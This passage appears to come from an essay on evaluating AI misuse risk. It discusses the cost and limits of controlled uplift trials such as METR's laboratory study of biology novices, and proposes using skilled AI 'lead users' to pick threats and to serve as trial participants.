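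Researchers can run a trial only on a threat that somebody has already imagined. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that their own method has this limit. It asks whether a model could plausibly serve a given misuse, how well it does so, and whether people actually use it that way. They add that observed use can reveal what to test next. Trials are also slow and narrow. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year, for one kind of threat. A panel of lead users could help researchers choose which threat to test next.

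Lead users would also be useful as participants. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models. METR notes that 40 per cent of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. People in that group who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, though the estimate was very uncertain, so it is unclear whether more use alone would help. A future trial could add a group of people who are new to biology but exceptionally skilled with AI. If they succeeded where other novices failed, the developer would know that the model could already provide the help those novices lacked, and that they might need only a better scaffold or a few months' practice.
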